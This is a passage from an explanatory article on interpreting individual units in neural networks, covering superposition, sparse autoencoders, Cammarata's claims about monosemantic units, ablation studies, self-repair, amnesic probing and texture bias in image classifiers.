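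The mixtures matched about 80 percent fewer distinct concepts in the annotated photographs than the original units did, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If units were arbitrary directions, the mixtures should have matched just as many.

Single units in that layer match human concepts far more often than random mixtures of those units do. A likely reason is that the rectifier acts on each unit separately, which favours aligning features with units during training. The result does not show that each unit has one job, because Network Dissection's cut-off for a match is low.

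Bolukbasi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in BERT, where random directions produced convincing patterns as often as units did. Their units were the combined outputs of a layer, with no rectifier applied to each one, so there was less reason for features to align with individual units. They also tested whether people could see some pattern among ten sentences, which is a much easier test to pass than overlap with outlined objects.

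### Taking the mixtures apart

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo superposition. It rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary that it learns:

$$h\approx b+\sum_j z_j d_j,\qquad z_j\ge 0$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activations across all the layer's units, and $z_j$ measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training reduces the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total of the $z_j$, so that most are zero for any one input. In the two-unit example, a successful dictionary would contain the cat, car and flower rows and would rewrite the activations (1, 0) as one cat plus one car.

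Much of this work concerns language models, but in 2024 researchers applied the same method to the early layers of InceptionV1. They found curve detectors that were not apparent from single units and that filled gaps in the range of angles. *Curve Detectors* had described the original units as together covering all orientations, so the family was less complete than it had looked. The dictionary also separated some polysemantic units into parts that were easier to label. This is decent evidence that examining single units misses some of what a layer represents, even in early layers, where units are easiest to interpret.

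A clean label for a dictionary entry doesn't guarantee that the network itself uses that feature. The approximation always loses something, and a stronger penalty gives neater entries but also a larger error. Other sets of entries are also possible. The penalty is the same for an activation of 2 on one "dog" entry as for an activation of 1 on each of two identical copies, and one dictionary may have a single entry for dogs while another has an entry for each breed. When researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, the usual summary scores often failed to show whether an entry reflected anything the model had learned.

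### The cat-and-car unit again

Cammarata, who now works at the AI interpretability company Goodfire, challenges the reason for building these dictionaries in an essay he describes as informal and as a working hypothesis. His main claim is that the famous examples of superposition were mistakes caused by weak tools and an old network design.

The new label for unit 4e:55 is "V shape". 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese article about the essay, reports that the unit responds to the pointed face of a fox, jets of flame, the tapering front of a car and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it most. The researchers changed their method in two ways. They looked at what suppresses a unit, and they adjusted the regularization in feature visualization so that the optimized image excites the unit through the same earlier activations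 as real photographs do. Before this adjustment, the optimizer added whiskers and fur, probably because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs, and the researchers mistook these additions for what the unit detects.

The second change addresses a known problem. Geirhos and colleagues had shown that optimized images and photographs of the same category produce very different activations in most of InceptionV1's layers. The new label also allows predictions that the old one did not. Someone who thought the unit detected cats and cars would not have expected it to respond to a fireboat.

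Still, a list of V-shaped things that activate the unit shows only that it responds to some V shapes. The label would be too broad if most V shapes in ordinary photographs didn't activate the unit. The clearer pictures may also be partly due to how the method was tuned. Measuring the unit's response to a large random set of photographs, some with V shapes and some without, would settle both points.

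The essay also reinterprets a circuit from *Zoom In* in which a car feature appeared to spread into a group of dog units. According to 高, these units detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera, which is as useful for cars as for dogs. Cammarata adds that superposition needs a later unit that reads the combination, as the cat-reading unit did in the two-unit example. He reports that nothing in InceptionV1 reads this combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

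That is a serious gap in the evidence, though there is other evidence for superposition. In 2023, researchers trained probes on small sets of units in language models and reported clear examples of units that represent one feature and of features spread over several polysemantic units. But a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, so these results do not fully resolve Cammarata's challenge.

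### Retraining InceptionV1

If networks combine unrelated things in one unit because they have too few units, a smaller network should do it more. Cammarata tested this by retraining InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that other researchers had later introduced to help deep layers learn. For the main comparison, he kept the network's size and training data the same. Almost none of the units in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the new version.

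He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Units in the small networks covered broader categories rather than mixing unrelated things. One unit responded to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate units for particular kinds. This is the most informative experiment in the essay because the two explanations predict different results. In the three-feature example, a network short of units pairs cats equally well with cars or flowers, while a network that merges similar things would have a unit for "vehicles".

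The result applies more to the new networks than to the old one. When Cammarata retrains InceptionV1 with its original design, the late layers are still messy, and he attributes this to faults in the architecture that make those layers overflow. He followed the least legible units through training and found that they expanded to cover neighbouring subjects that made sense. Much of the literature rests on the original network, and labels for its late units therefore remain less tidy than the headline figure suggests. "Easy to interpret" is also a lower standard than predicting a unit's response to less extreme images, which Zimmermann and colleagues found hard for people.

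### Two ends and many branches

For language models, Cammarata counts *poles* instead of units. In many recent models, a unit combines two weighted sums of its input $x$. One sum acts as a gate, and the other sets the sign and size of what passes through it:

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are two lists of weights. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. If the gate sum is 4 and the other sum is 2, the activation is about 7.9. Changing the other sum to −2 makes it −7.9. If the gate sum is −4, the activation stays within about 0.15 of zero for either value of the other sum. A unit can therefore respond strongly in either direction, and each direction, or pole, can have its own subject. Labelling the poles separately gives every unit two labels, even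 if neither pole responds to a mixture of subjects.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, Cammarata and colleagues estimate that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Earlier figures were much lower. In a small one-layer model that the AI company Anthropic studied in 2023, the median unit scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The OpenAI project of the same year, which Cammarata started, counted about 1.7 percent of units in GPT-2 XL as interpretable by its loosest measure. These studies used different models, labellers and standards, so the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent does not measure how much easier the newer models' units are to interpret.

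Cammarata calls the process that produces these offshoots *recursive generalization*. As training proceeds, a unit starts responding to subjects related to its first one, and then to subjects related to those. One unit began by detecting the letters "iy", then also came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In 高's image example, a unit might start with yellow rapeseed flowers, spread to other yellow things and to round things, then to dogs photographed in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

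Someone who saw only the ends of such a chain would call the unit polysemantic. Unlike in superposition, every step has a reason, so the grouping contains information about how the network generalizes. But labelling such a unit poses some of the same practical difficulty. "The letters iy" accurately describes where that unit started but would not predict its response to "do it yourself". An accurate label has to list the branches or describe the path between them.

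A patient person can find a chain of associations between almost any two things, so the evidence has to come from a unit's history. The intermediate steps should appear one after another as the network trains. Cammarata reports that he has watched units develop and has seen this pattern everywhere he has looked.

### Removing, detecting and imitating activations

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a companion study with more measurements, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Such a model divides many of its units into groups called experts, and a component called the router selects a few experts to run for each token.

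To test how many activations matter, they first kept only the strongest 7.8 percent of the activations in the chosen experts for each token and set the rest to zero. The model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9 percent. If the loss was 2.0 before the change, the model typically gave the right token a probability of $e^{-2.0}$, or 13.5 percent. A 2.9 percent rise would lower this to $e^{-2.058}$, or 12.8 percent.

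This result partly answers the previous section's objection that labels based on a unit's strongest responses miss most of its activity. If the weaker activations have little effect on the model's output, a label that ignores them may still cover the activations that matter. Tigges and colleagues report that a unit has most of its effect when its activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. However, La Rosa and colleagues found image classifiers that use several ranges of activation, so this may not hold for all networks.

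The researchers then counted each unit's jobs by tracing which earlier units drove it on a particular occasion and which later units used its output, and grouping occasions with similar patterns into *modes*. This replaced comparing the texts that excite a unit as the main test. Most units had one mode, or one that affected the model's output far more than the others. Units with several modes had only a few. The researchers say explicitly that some units are truly polysemantic.

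Finally, AI agents experimented on the units and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A language model read a description and predicted whether the unit would fire in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A simulation from the description replaced the unit's real activations. It recovered 73 percent of the damage that removing the unit had caused, as a share of the most that could be restored.
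- From the description, agents wrote text that excited units more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The simulation test is the most demanding, but it covers only strong activations. Passing it shows that the description captures something the model depends on, and this is harder than achieving a good correlation because errors count in proportion to the harm they do. The other two tests have the weaknesses that Oikarinen and colleagues identified. Comparison with random text can reward a label that is too broad, since "American states" would distinguish passages about Colorado from random ones almost as well as "Colorado" does. Writing text that excites a unit can reward a label that is too narrow.

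### More units in larger models

The 7.8 percent figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It measured the share of its units each model had to keep when the permitted rise in loss was fixed at 2.9 percent.

In all four families of *dense* models, which run all their units on every token, the share of units needed for each token fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many units as the smallest, so the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold.

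| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Units needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The study also found that the original 7.8 percent excludes the model's *shared expert*, which runs on every token and which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. With its units included, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active units. If the selection is made from all the active units, 12 percent are enough to stay within the same loss.

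A unit in an expert can look selective simply because the expert receives mostly one kind of text, such as legal text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with an ordinary clustering program instead of the router, and the units looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. No one has run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

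These results don't contradict the claim that most units have one job, despite the study's title. A model could need 286,000 units to predict a token and still have a clear label for each of them. The replication shows that larger models need more labels to cover one prediction, which makes the labels harder to use even if every one is right. In its next study, inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 percent estimate itself.

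### Which texts, and how much progress?

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a unit's apparent subject could change from one dataset to another, and the new figures may also depend on the dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents were used to produce them. People want to interpret language models largely because the models sometimes behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations, so success on familiar text is less interesting. testingthewaters suggests testing on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, random words, odd tokens known to cause strange behaviour, developers' system prompts, and attempts to get round a model's safety training. The post also proposes a useful minimum standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

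Other researchers doubted the essay's importance more than its observations. Newsroom America (2026) summarizes their remarks from MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the leading models and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression.

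Potts's criticism was reasonable in October, when the language-model figures were preliminary estimates. The November measurements address some of it, at least for one model. Hilton's point is compatible with most of Cammarata's claims about units, because knowing what each unit responds to would not explain how the units interact. Cammarata has said that some readers took the claims too far and that it remains open how much combinations of units matter.

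### What counts as one job?

Every figure in this dispute depends on what researchers count as a single job. Cammarata describes a unit in Qwen3-32B that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose 0.1 percent of all tokens activate such a unit strongly, all in passages about the *Titanic*, and another 2.9 percent activate it weakly, all in passages about other ships. A researcher who counts only activations above half the maximum will find a *Titanic* unit, while one who counts the top 3 percent of tokens will find that 29 out of 30 come from passages about other ships.

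Tools can also make a unit appear to have more jobs than it does. Some apparently unrelated firings of the *Titanic* unit turned out to come just before the word "boat". The software had missed this because it looked only at earlier words. Even with perfect tools, researchers would still have to judge, for example, whether two similar idioms in different languages are one job or two. Cammarata thinks this choice matters little and that why things share a unit matters more. He gives a single percentage mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

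Tigges and colleagues also point out that a unit's responses may seem unrelated until someone understands the computation they support. One of their units responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. If the shared ending "-ado" connects the two, whether the unit has one job or two depends on whether word endings count as concepts.

This freedom is limited because a broader label also makes more predictions. A unit labelled "words that end in -ado" should also respond to "avocado" and "desperado". A count of jobs is therefore most informative alongside a measure that penalizes labels for being too broad or too narrow, such as the F1 score. Researchers can also count jobs by what a unit passes on instead of what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that, counted this way, a unit contributes two unrelated concepts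 at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer.

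## Does the network use what the label names?

A label can correctly describe what activates a unit in every photograph even if the unit's response doesn't affect the network's output. The unit's weights to the next layer may be tiny, or its influence may cancel out. For example, if two later units receive a dog unit's response with equal weights, and a class score adds one unit's output and subtracts the other's, the dog unit's response doesn't change the score. Training only pushes weights in directions that reduce the error, so it won't necessarily remove a response that has no effect on the error. To find out whether later layers rely on a unit, researchers alter its response and measure how the output changes.

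### Replacing an activation

An *ablation* replaces a unit's activation $a$ with some other value $r$ and leaves all the weights alone. Its effect on an image $x$ is

$$\Delta(x)=s(x;\,a)-s(x;\,r)$$

where $s$ is the class score, first with the unit intact and then with the replacement. A positive effect means that the unit's response raised the score for that class, and a negative one means that it lowered it.

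The result depends on the value that replaces the unit's activation. Suppose a snow unit has an activation of 4 on a photograph of a ski resort and adds three times its activation, or 12, to the score for "ski resort".

| Replacement | Value | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 12 |
| Average over the dataset | 1 | 9 |
| Activation on a photograph of a beach | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Activation on a snowier ski resort | 5 | −3 |

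All four effects are correct, but they compare the photograph with different things. Replacing the response with zero measures what it adds compared with no response. Using the average compares the photograph with a typical one, and using a value from another input compares it with that input. The claim "the snow unit matters to this classification" is therefore incomplete without the alternative used for comparison.

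Any of the replacements can also put the network into a state that no real image would produce. Some units are almost never at zero. A unit's average may also be a value it never takes. For example, a unit that is at 0 on nine images out of ten and at 10 on the tenth has an average of 1. A value taken from another image is one that the unit does produce, but it may not fit with the other activations, which still come from the first image.

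In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed more and more units from networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting each removed unit's activation either to zero or to its average. Using the average damaged performance significantly more, so they used zero in the rest of their work. The average may do more damage because it makes hundreds of mostly inactive units slightly active at once.

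Most studies report accuracy over many images instead of the change in score. Accuracy changes only when the network's answer changes, so it stays the same if the right class leads by 10 points and its score drops by 9.

### The dispute over selective units

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than units that respond to many. They measured selectivity as

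$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 6 on one class and 2 on the rest scores 0.5.

A unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much damage removing it would do. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In an ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units, or optimizing images to excite them, might be misleading. They also noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features that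 several classes share, such as snow.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They agreed that removing one unit hardly changes overall accuracy, but looked at each class separately. They studied an AlexNet trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

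These results are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over 365 equally common classes. A loss of 23 points on one class lowers it by 23/365, or 0.06 points. Even a network that could no longer recognize any bedrooms would lose less than 0.3 points overall.

Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, since some class will always lose a few images by chance. But each class had 200 test photographs, so the loss on youth hostels is 46 photographs. Zhou and colleagues also rotated the layer's activations at random, as in the earlier test of whether units are special directions, and removed the resulting mixtures. This did less damage to the worst-hit classes than removing real units did.

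A unit's label only partly predicts which class loses the most accuracy when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict that class from how well the unit's activations overlapped with each annotated concept. On units from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 39 percent of the time. That is far better than chance with 365 classes, but for most units the matching concepts failed to identify the class that lost the most. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that the class that loses accuracy isn't always the one the unit prefers, and that gains in other classes can offset the loss.

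Ablation can show that a trained network relies on its selective units, but not that it needed to learn such units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks can largely do without class selectivity and that reducing it sometimes improves them. So the bed unit matters in the AlexNet that has it, but another network might recognize bedrooms equally well without one. For someone explaining a particular network, the relevant question is whether that network relies on the unit.

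### Ski resorts, trees and doors

In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues used a version of VGG-16 that classified scenes. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt recognition of a given class. They used training images for the ranking and new ones for the tests. For ski resorts, the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

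| Units in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Without the 20 units most important for recognizing ski resorts, the network could barely tell a ski resort from anything else, but its overall scene classification was almost as accurate as before. With only those 20, it still recognized most ski resorts but almost nothing else. The pattern held for the other classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units left accuracy on that class at 53.0 percent, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points compared with the full network.

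This is strong evidence that the network relies on a few units for each class. It is weaker evidence for the units' labels, because Bau and colleagues picked the units by their effect and then found that the labels made sense. A unit that responded to any large white area would probably also get the label "snow" and would also matter for recognising ski resorts. One could distinguish such a unit from a snow detector by comparing how removing it affects the classification of snowy slopes and of white buildings.

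A further experiment made the labels more convincing. Bau and colleagues made changes to a ski-resort photograph that a person would not notice, calculated to make the network answer "bedroom". The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and those for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Across 1,000 such attacks, the units whose activity changed most were those that ablation had ranked as important for the old and new answers.

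Bau and colleagues tested labels more directly in an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. A generator's units activate before the object appears, so a "tree unit" helps to draw trees instead of detecting them. This time they chose the units by their labels. In a generator of church scenes, they removed the 20 units in one layer whose activations best matched the trees in the finished pictures. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 percent. Other objects stayed as they were, and the generator filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden.

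Forcing 20 door units to a high activation worked well for adding doors to buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never added a door to the sky or a tree. The generator also adapted the door's size and style to the building. So "draws doors" is a fair label for what these units do in a suitable place, but the later layers determine whether a place is suitable, and the label does not describe how.

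*GAN Dissection* (2018), an earlier study of the same kind of generator, found that the effect of removing units also depends on the object and the scene. Removing 20 units from a generator of conference rooms erased most of the people, curtains and windows, but only shrank the tables and chairs. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues also found pictures with large windows in which their best window unit was inactive, so other units must be able to produce windows.

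### What ablation can hide or invent

Removing a unit may change nothing if other units can have the same effect. Suppose two units both have an activation of 1, and we remove one by setting its activation to 0. A later unit that computes $1-\max(0,\,1-a_1-a_2)$ would still output 1, but the output of one that computes $\max(0,\,a_1+a_2-1)$ would fall from 1 to 0.

| Later unit | Both intact | One removed | Both removed |
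|---|---|---|---|
| Needs either | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs both | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If either of two units can produce the output alone, removing just one has no effect, although removing both destroys the output. If both units are needed, each appears responsible for the whole output, and their separate effects add up to twice the total. Single-unit effects therefore can't be treated as each unit's share of the output. Removing units in groups helps to show their combined effect. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the ten most damaging units for a class, chosen one after another, lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units had almost no effect. But a layer of 512 units contains 130,816 pairs and far more groups of three or more, so researchers can test only a small fraction of them.

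Redundancy also depends on how the network learned. In *dropout*, the training program switches off random units at each step, which discourages the network from depending on any one of them. Zhou and colleagues trained a network this way, switching off half of the units in the last convolutional layer at each step. Removing a single unit from that layer afterwards did much less harm to any class than it did in a network trained without dropout, but removing units from the layer before it did more.

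Later layers can also hide an effect by changing their own output when something is removed. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, call this self-repair, following work by Thomas McGrath and colleagues on language models. They studied the network in CLIP that turns images into embeddings. When they set all the units in one late layer to their averages and let the rest of the network run, accuracy on ImageNet was 52.3 percent. When they instead removed only what those units contributed to the output through later *attention* layers, which move information between parts of the image, accuracy was 29.6 percent. In this second test, the later layers ran on the original activations, so they could not adjust.

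The gap of 23 points suggests that a simple ablation can seriously understate what a layer contributes. But the gap doesn't measure self-repair alone, because the second procedure also creates a mismatch in which the later layers' computations still reflect a contribution that is missing from the output.

Ablation can also make a unit seem important when it isn't. Morcos and colleagues warned that fixing a unit at a value it rarely takes could drastically hurt performance, and that the drop would reflect the unusual value more than the unit's normal function. With enough units and classes to choose from, a researcher will also find some striking combination by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which standard methods, including ones that intervene on the network, gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights.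 The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which the usual statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. Zhou and colleagues did a simple version of this when they removed random units or random mixtures of units.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even a clean and repeatable ablation effect can suggest the wrong function. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) is the standard warning. It applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a fully understood processor used in early Apple and Atari machines. Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 transistors, removed one transistor at a time, and checked whether the processor could still start each of three video games.

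Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these transistors were necessary for only one game because they belong to simple circuits, such as ones that add numbers, which that game happened to need while starting up and the others did not. A researcher who knew nothing about processors might label one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", but testing different games would probably have changed which transistors seemed specific to a single game.

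Recording the transistors' activity was also misleading. Jonas and Kording found five transistors whose switching varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although none was directly related to it. A neuroscientist would have called them tuned to brightness, much as people call a unit in a network an edge detector.

The same mistake is possible with the bed unit. Someone who looked only at the effect of removing it might call it a "youth hostel unit". "Beds" is a better label because it fits the photographs that activate the unit and also explains why removing it impairs recognition of both youth hostels and bedrooms. Evidence about a unit's input and evidence about its effect can each mislead, but they are less likely to mislead in the same direction. As a remedy, Jonas and Kording also suggest testing behaviour that needs only one kind of computation. The adding circuits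 would have been much easier to identify if the processor had done nothing but add.

### Removing information from a whole layer

A successful linear probe leaves the same doubt as a label, because information that a probe can read may be of no use to the network. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned the probe into an ablation. They trained a probe to read a property from BERT's last layer and then removed the direction $w$ that the probe relied on from the activations $h$:

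$$h'=h-(w\cdot h)\,w$$

With $w$ scaled to length one, $h'$ has no component along $w$. If $h$ is (3, 4) and $w$ is (1, 0), then $h'$ is (0, 4). They then trained a new probe on what remained, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. They measured how well BERT still predicted words and, as a control, removed the same number of random directions.

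Probes were 85 percent accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the most common answer. Yet removing this information from BERT barely changed its word prediction accuracy, which was 94.0 percent before and 94.2 percent after. Probes identified detailed parts of speech with similar accuracy, 90 percent, but removing that information lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 12.3 percent. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal reduced word prediction accuracy.

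In this version of the test, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about where phrases start lowered BERT's score by 0.8 points, so BERT may have made slight use of that information. The researchers also suggest that BERT might use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one.

The large drop for parts of speech was mostly a side effect of how much the method removed. It took out 585 directions from a space of 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions had already lowered word prediction to 56.5 percent. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two methods that remove only 45 directions, one for each part of speech. Word prediction fell to 65 percent with one method and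 71 percent with the other, while removing 45 random directions had almost no effect. So BERT does use parts of speech, but removing them lowers word prediction by 23 to 29 points, not 82. The retest didn't cover phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable.

### Labels for what a unit contributes

Ablation measures how much a unit matters, but not what it contributes. In many recent networks, each layer adds its output to a running total, and a unit's share of that output is its activation times a fixed list of weights, called its *output vector*. Only the activation changes with the input, so a researcher can label the vector directly by finding which answers it makes more likely.

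Gandelsman and colleagues labelled units in CLIP, which embeds images and texts in one space, by their effect on the final embedding. They traced each unit's contribution through the later attention layers, found that it nearly always lay along one direction, and described that direction as a weighted sum of texts. One unit pushed the embedding towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet". A unit's contribution was significant for fewer than 2 percent of images.

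Gandelsman and colleagues then used the descriptions to predict mistakes. To make CLIP confuse dogs with deer, they looked for words that the relevant units associated with deer, and had an image generator draw dogs with those things but no deer. On average, CLIP mistook 22.7 percent of these pictures for deer, compared with 0.3 percent when the words came from random units. For four other pairs of classes, the success rate was only between 5 and 8 percent, so the descriptions are far from complete. Still, words from random units never succeeded more than 1.3 percent of the time on any pair. The descriptions also needed up to 128 texts per unit to come close to the network's original accuracy.

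Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared the two kinds of label for units and dictionary entries in language models. The usual kind came from the texts that activated an item most strongly. For the other kind, they either calculated which tokens the item's output vector favours or raised its activation artificially and recorded which tokens became more likely. A language model then turned these tokens into a description.

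The researchers tested each label in two ways. First, a language model used the label to write sentences that should or should not activate the unit or dictionary entry it described. In one version of Llama 3.1, the usual labels passed this test for 86 percent of units, and the output-based labels for 71 to 74 percent. Second, the researchers amplified the unit or entry while the model containing it wrote text, and a judge had to use the label to pick that text out of three. For dictionary entries in Gemma 2's residual stream, the usual labels passed 49 percent of the time and the output-based labels 55 to 57 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best.

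One feature was active in sentences about business and competition, and it made words about war more likely. Together, its inputs and effects suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", while either alone would suggest just a business feature or a war feature.

Shone and Dunlap describe a starker case, a unit in Llama 3.1 that raises the model's score for the name "John" in two unrelated contexts. One is a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The unit's automatic label, which describes when it activates, does not mention John. Someone comparing only the two inputs would probably call the unit polysemantic, although it promotes the same word both times. Its activation is negative in both cases, which reverses the effect of its output vector. If the output vector changes the score of "John" by −3 for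 each unit of activation, an activation of −2 raises that score by 6.

In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used such labels to choose units for detecting harmful text and steering models' behaviour, considering both what activates each unit and what it contributes. The units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the units worked about as well as trained methods.

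An accurate label for a unit's contribution doesn't show that the answer depends on that contribution. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many units before a model got a fact wrong, although most of the units involved represented something related to the fact. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred units were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. A model might therefore still answer "John" without the John unit, because other units also raise that word's score.

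## Why do labels not explain a particular decision?

Even if every unit's label correctly describes what activates the unit and which answers it supports, the labels don't explain why the network answered "elephant" rather than "cat" for a particular photograph. Most photographs contain evidence for several answers, and the network combines that evidence into scores. The labels describe the evidence but not how the network combines it, so the same list of labels can fit either answer.

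### The same labels, different decisions

An artificial image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Two classifiers, Network A and Network B, each have a unit that responds to cat outlines and a unit that responds to elephant skin. On this image, the outline unit has an activation of 2 and the skin unit has an activation of 3 in both networks. Network A multiplies the outline activation by 3 to get its cat score and the skin activation by 1 to get its elephant score. Network B multiplies them by 1 and 2 instead.

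| Network | Cat score | Elephant score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 3 = 3 | Cat |
| B | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 | Elephant |
| A with fifty small units | 6 | 3 + 50 × 0.1 = 8 | Elephant |
| A with a combining unit | 6 | 3 + 4 × 1 = 7 | Elephant |
| A with a weaker outline | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 3 | Elephant |

Networks A and B have the same units, labels and activations. In both, the outline unit supports "cat" and the skin unit supports "elephant", so labelling each unit with the answer it supports would not distinguish the networks either. They reach opposite decisions only because their weights differ.

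The remaining rows change network A in ways its two labels don't show. The fifty small units each add 0.1 to the elephant score. Nobody has labelled them because each does so little. Ablation would seem to confirm that they don't matter, since removing any one of them leaves "elephant" ahead by 7.9 to 6.

The combining unit computes max(0, outline + skin − 4), which is 1 for this image, and adds four times that value to the elephant score. Its activation would be 0 if the image had only the cat outline or only the elephant skin, so researchers who tested one cue at a time would never see its effect.

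In the last row, the network is unchanged, but a slightly different image lowers the outline activation to 0.8. "Cat outline" still describes what the unit responds to, but "cat" no longer has the highest score.

So an explanation made only of labels can leave out the weights, the interactions between units, the many small contributions, and the variation in a unit's activation across inputs that all fit its label. Experiments on real networks have found examples of each.

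### Real cats with elephant skin

The cat with elephant skin comes from an experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). They made 1,280 images with *style transfer*, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, using only source pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. A ResNet-50 classified the original photograph as a tabby cat, but gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64 percent for the version with elephant skin.

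People and networks sorted the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 96 percent of the time. The figure was 43 percent for AlexNet, 31 percent for InceptionV1, 22 percent for ResNet-50 and 17 percent for VGG-16.

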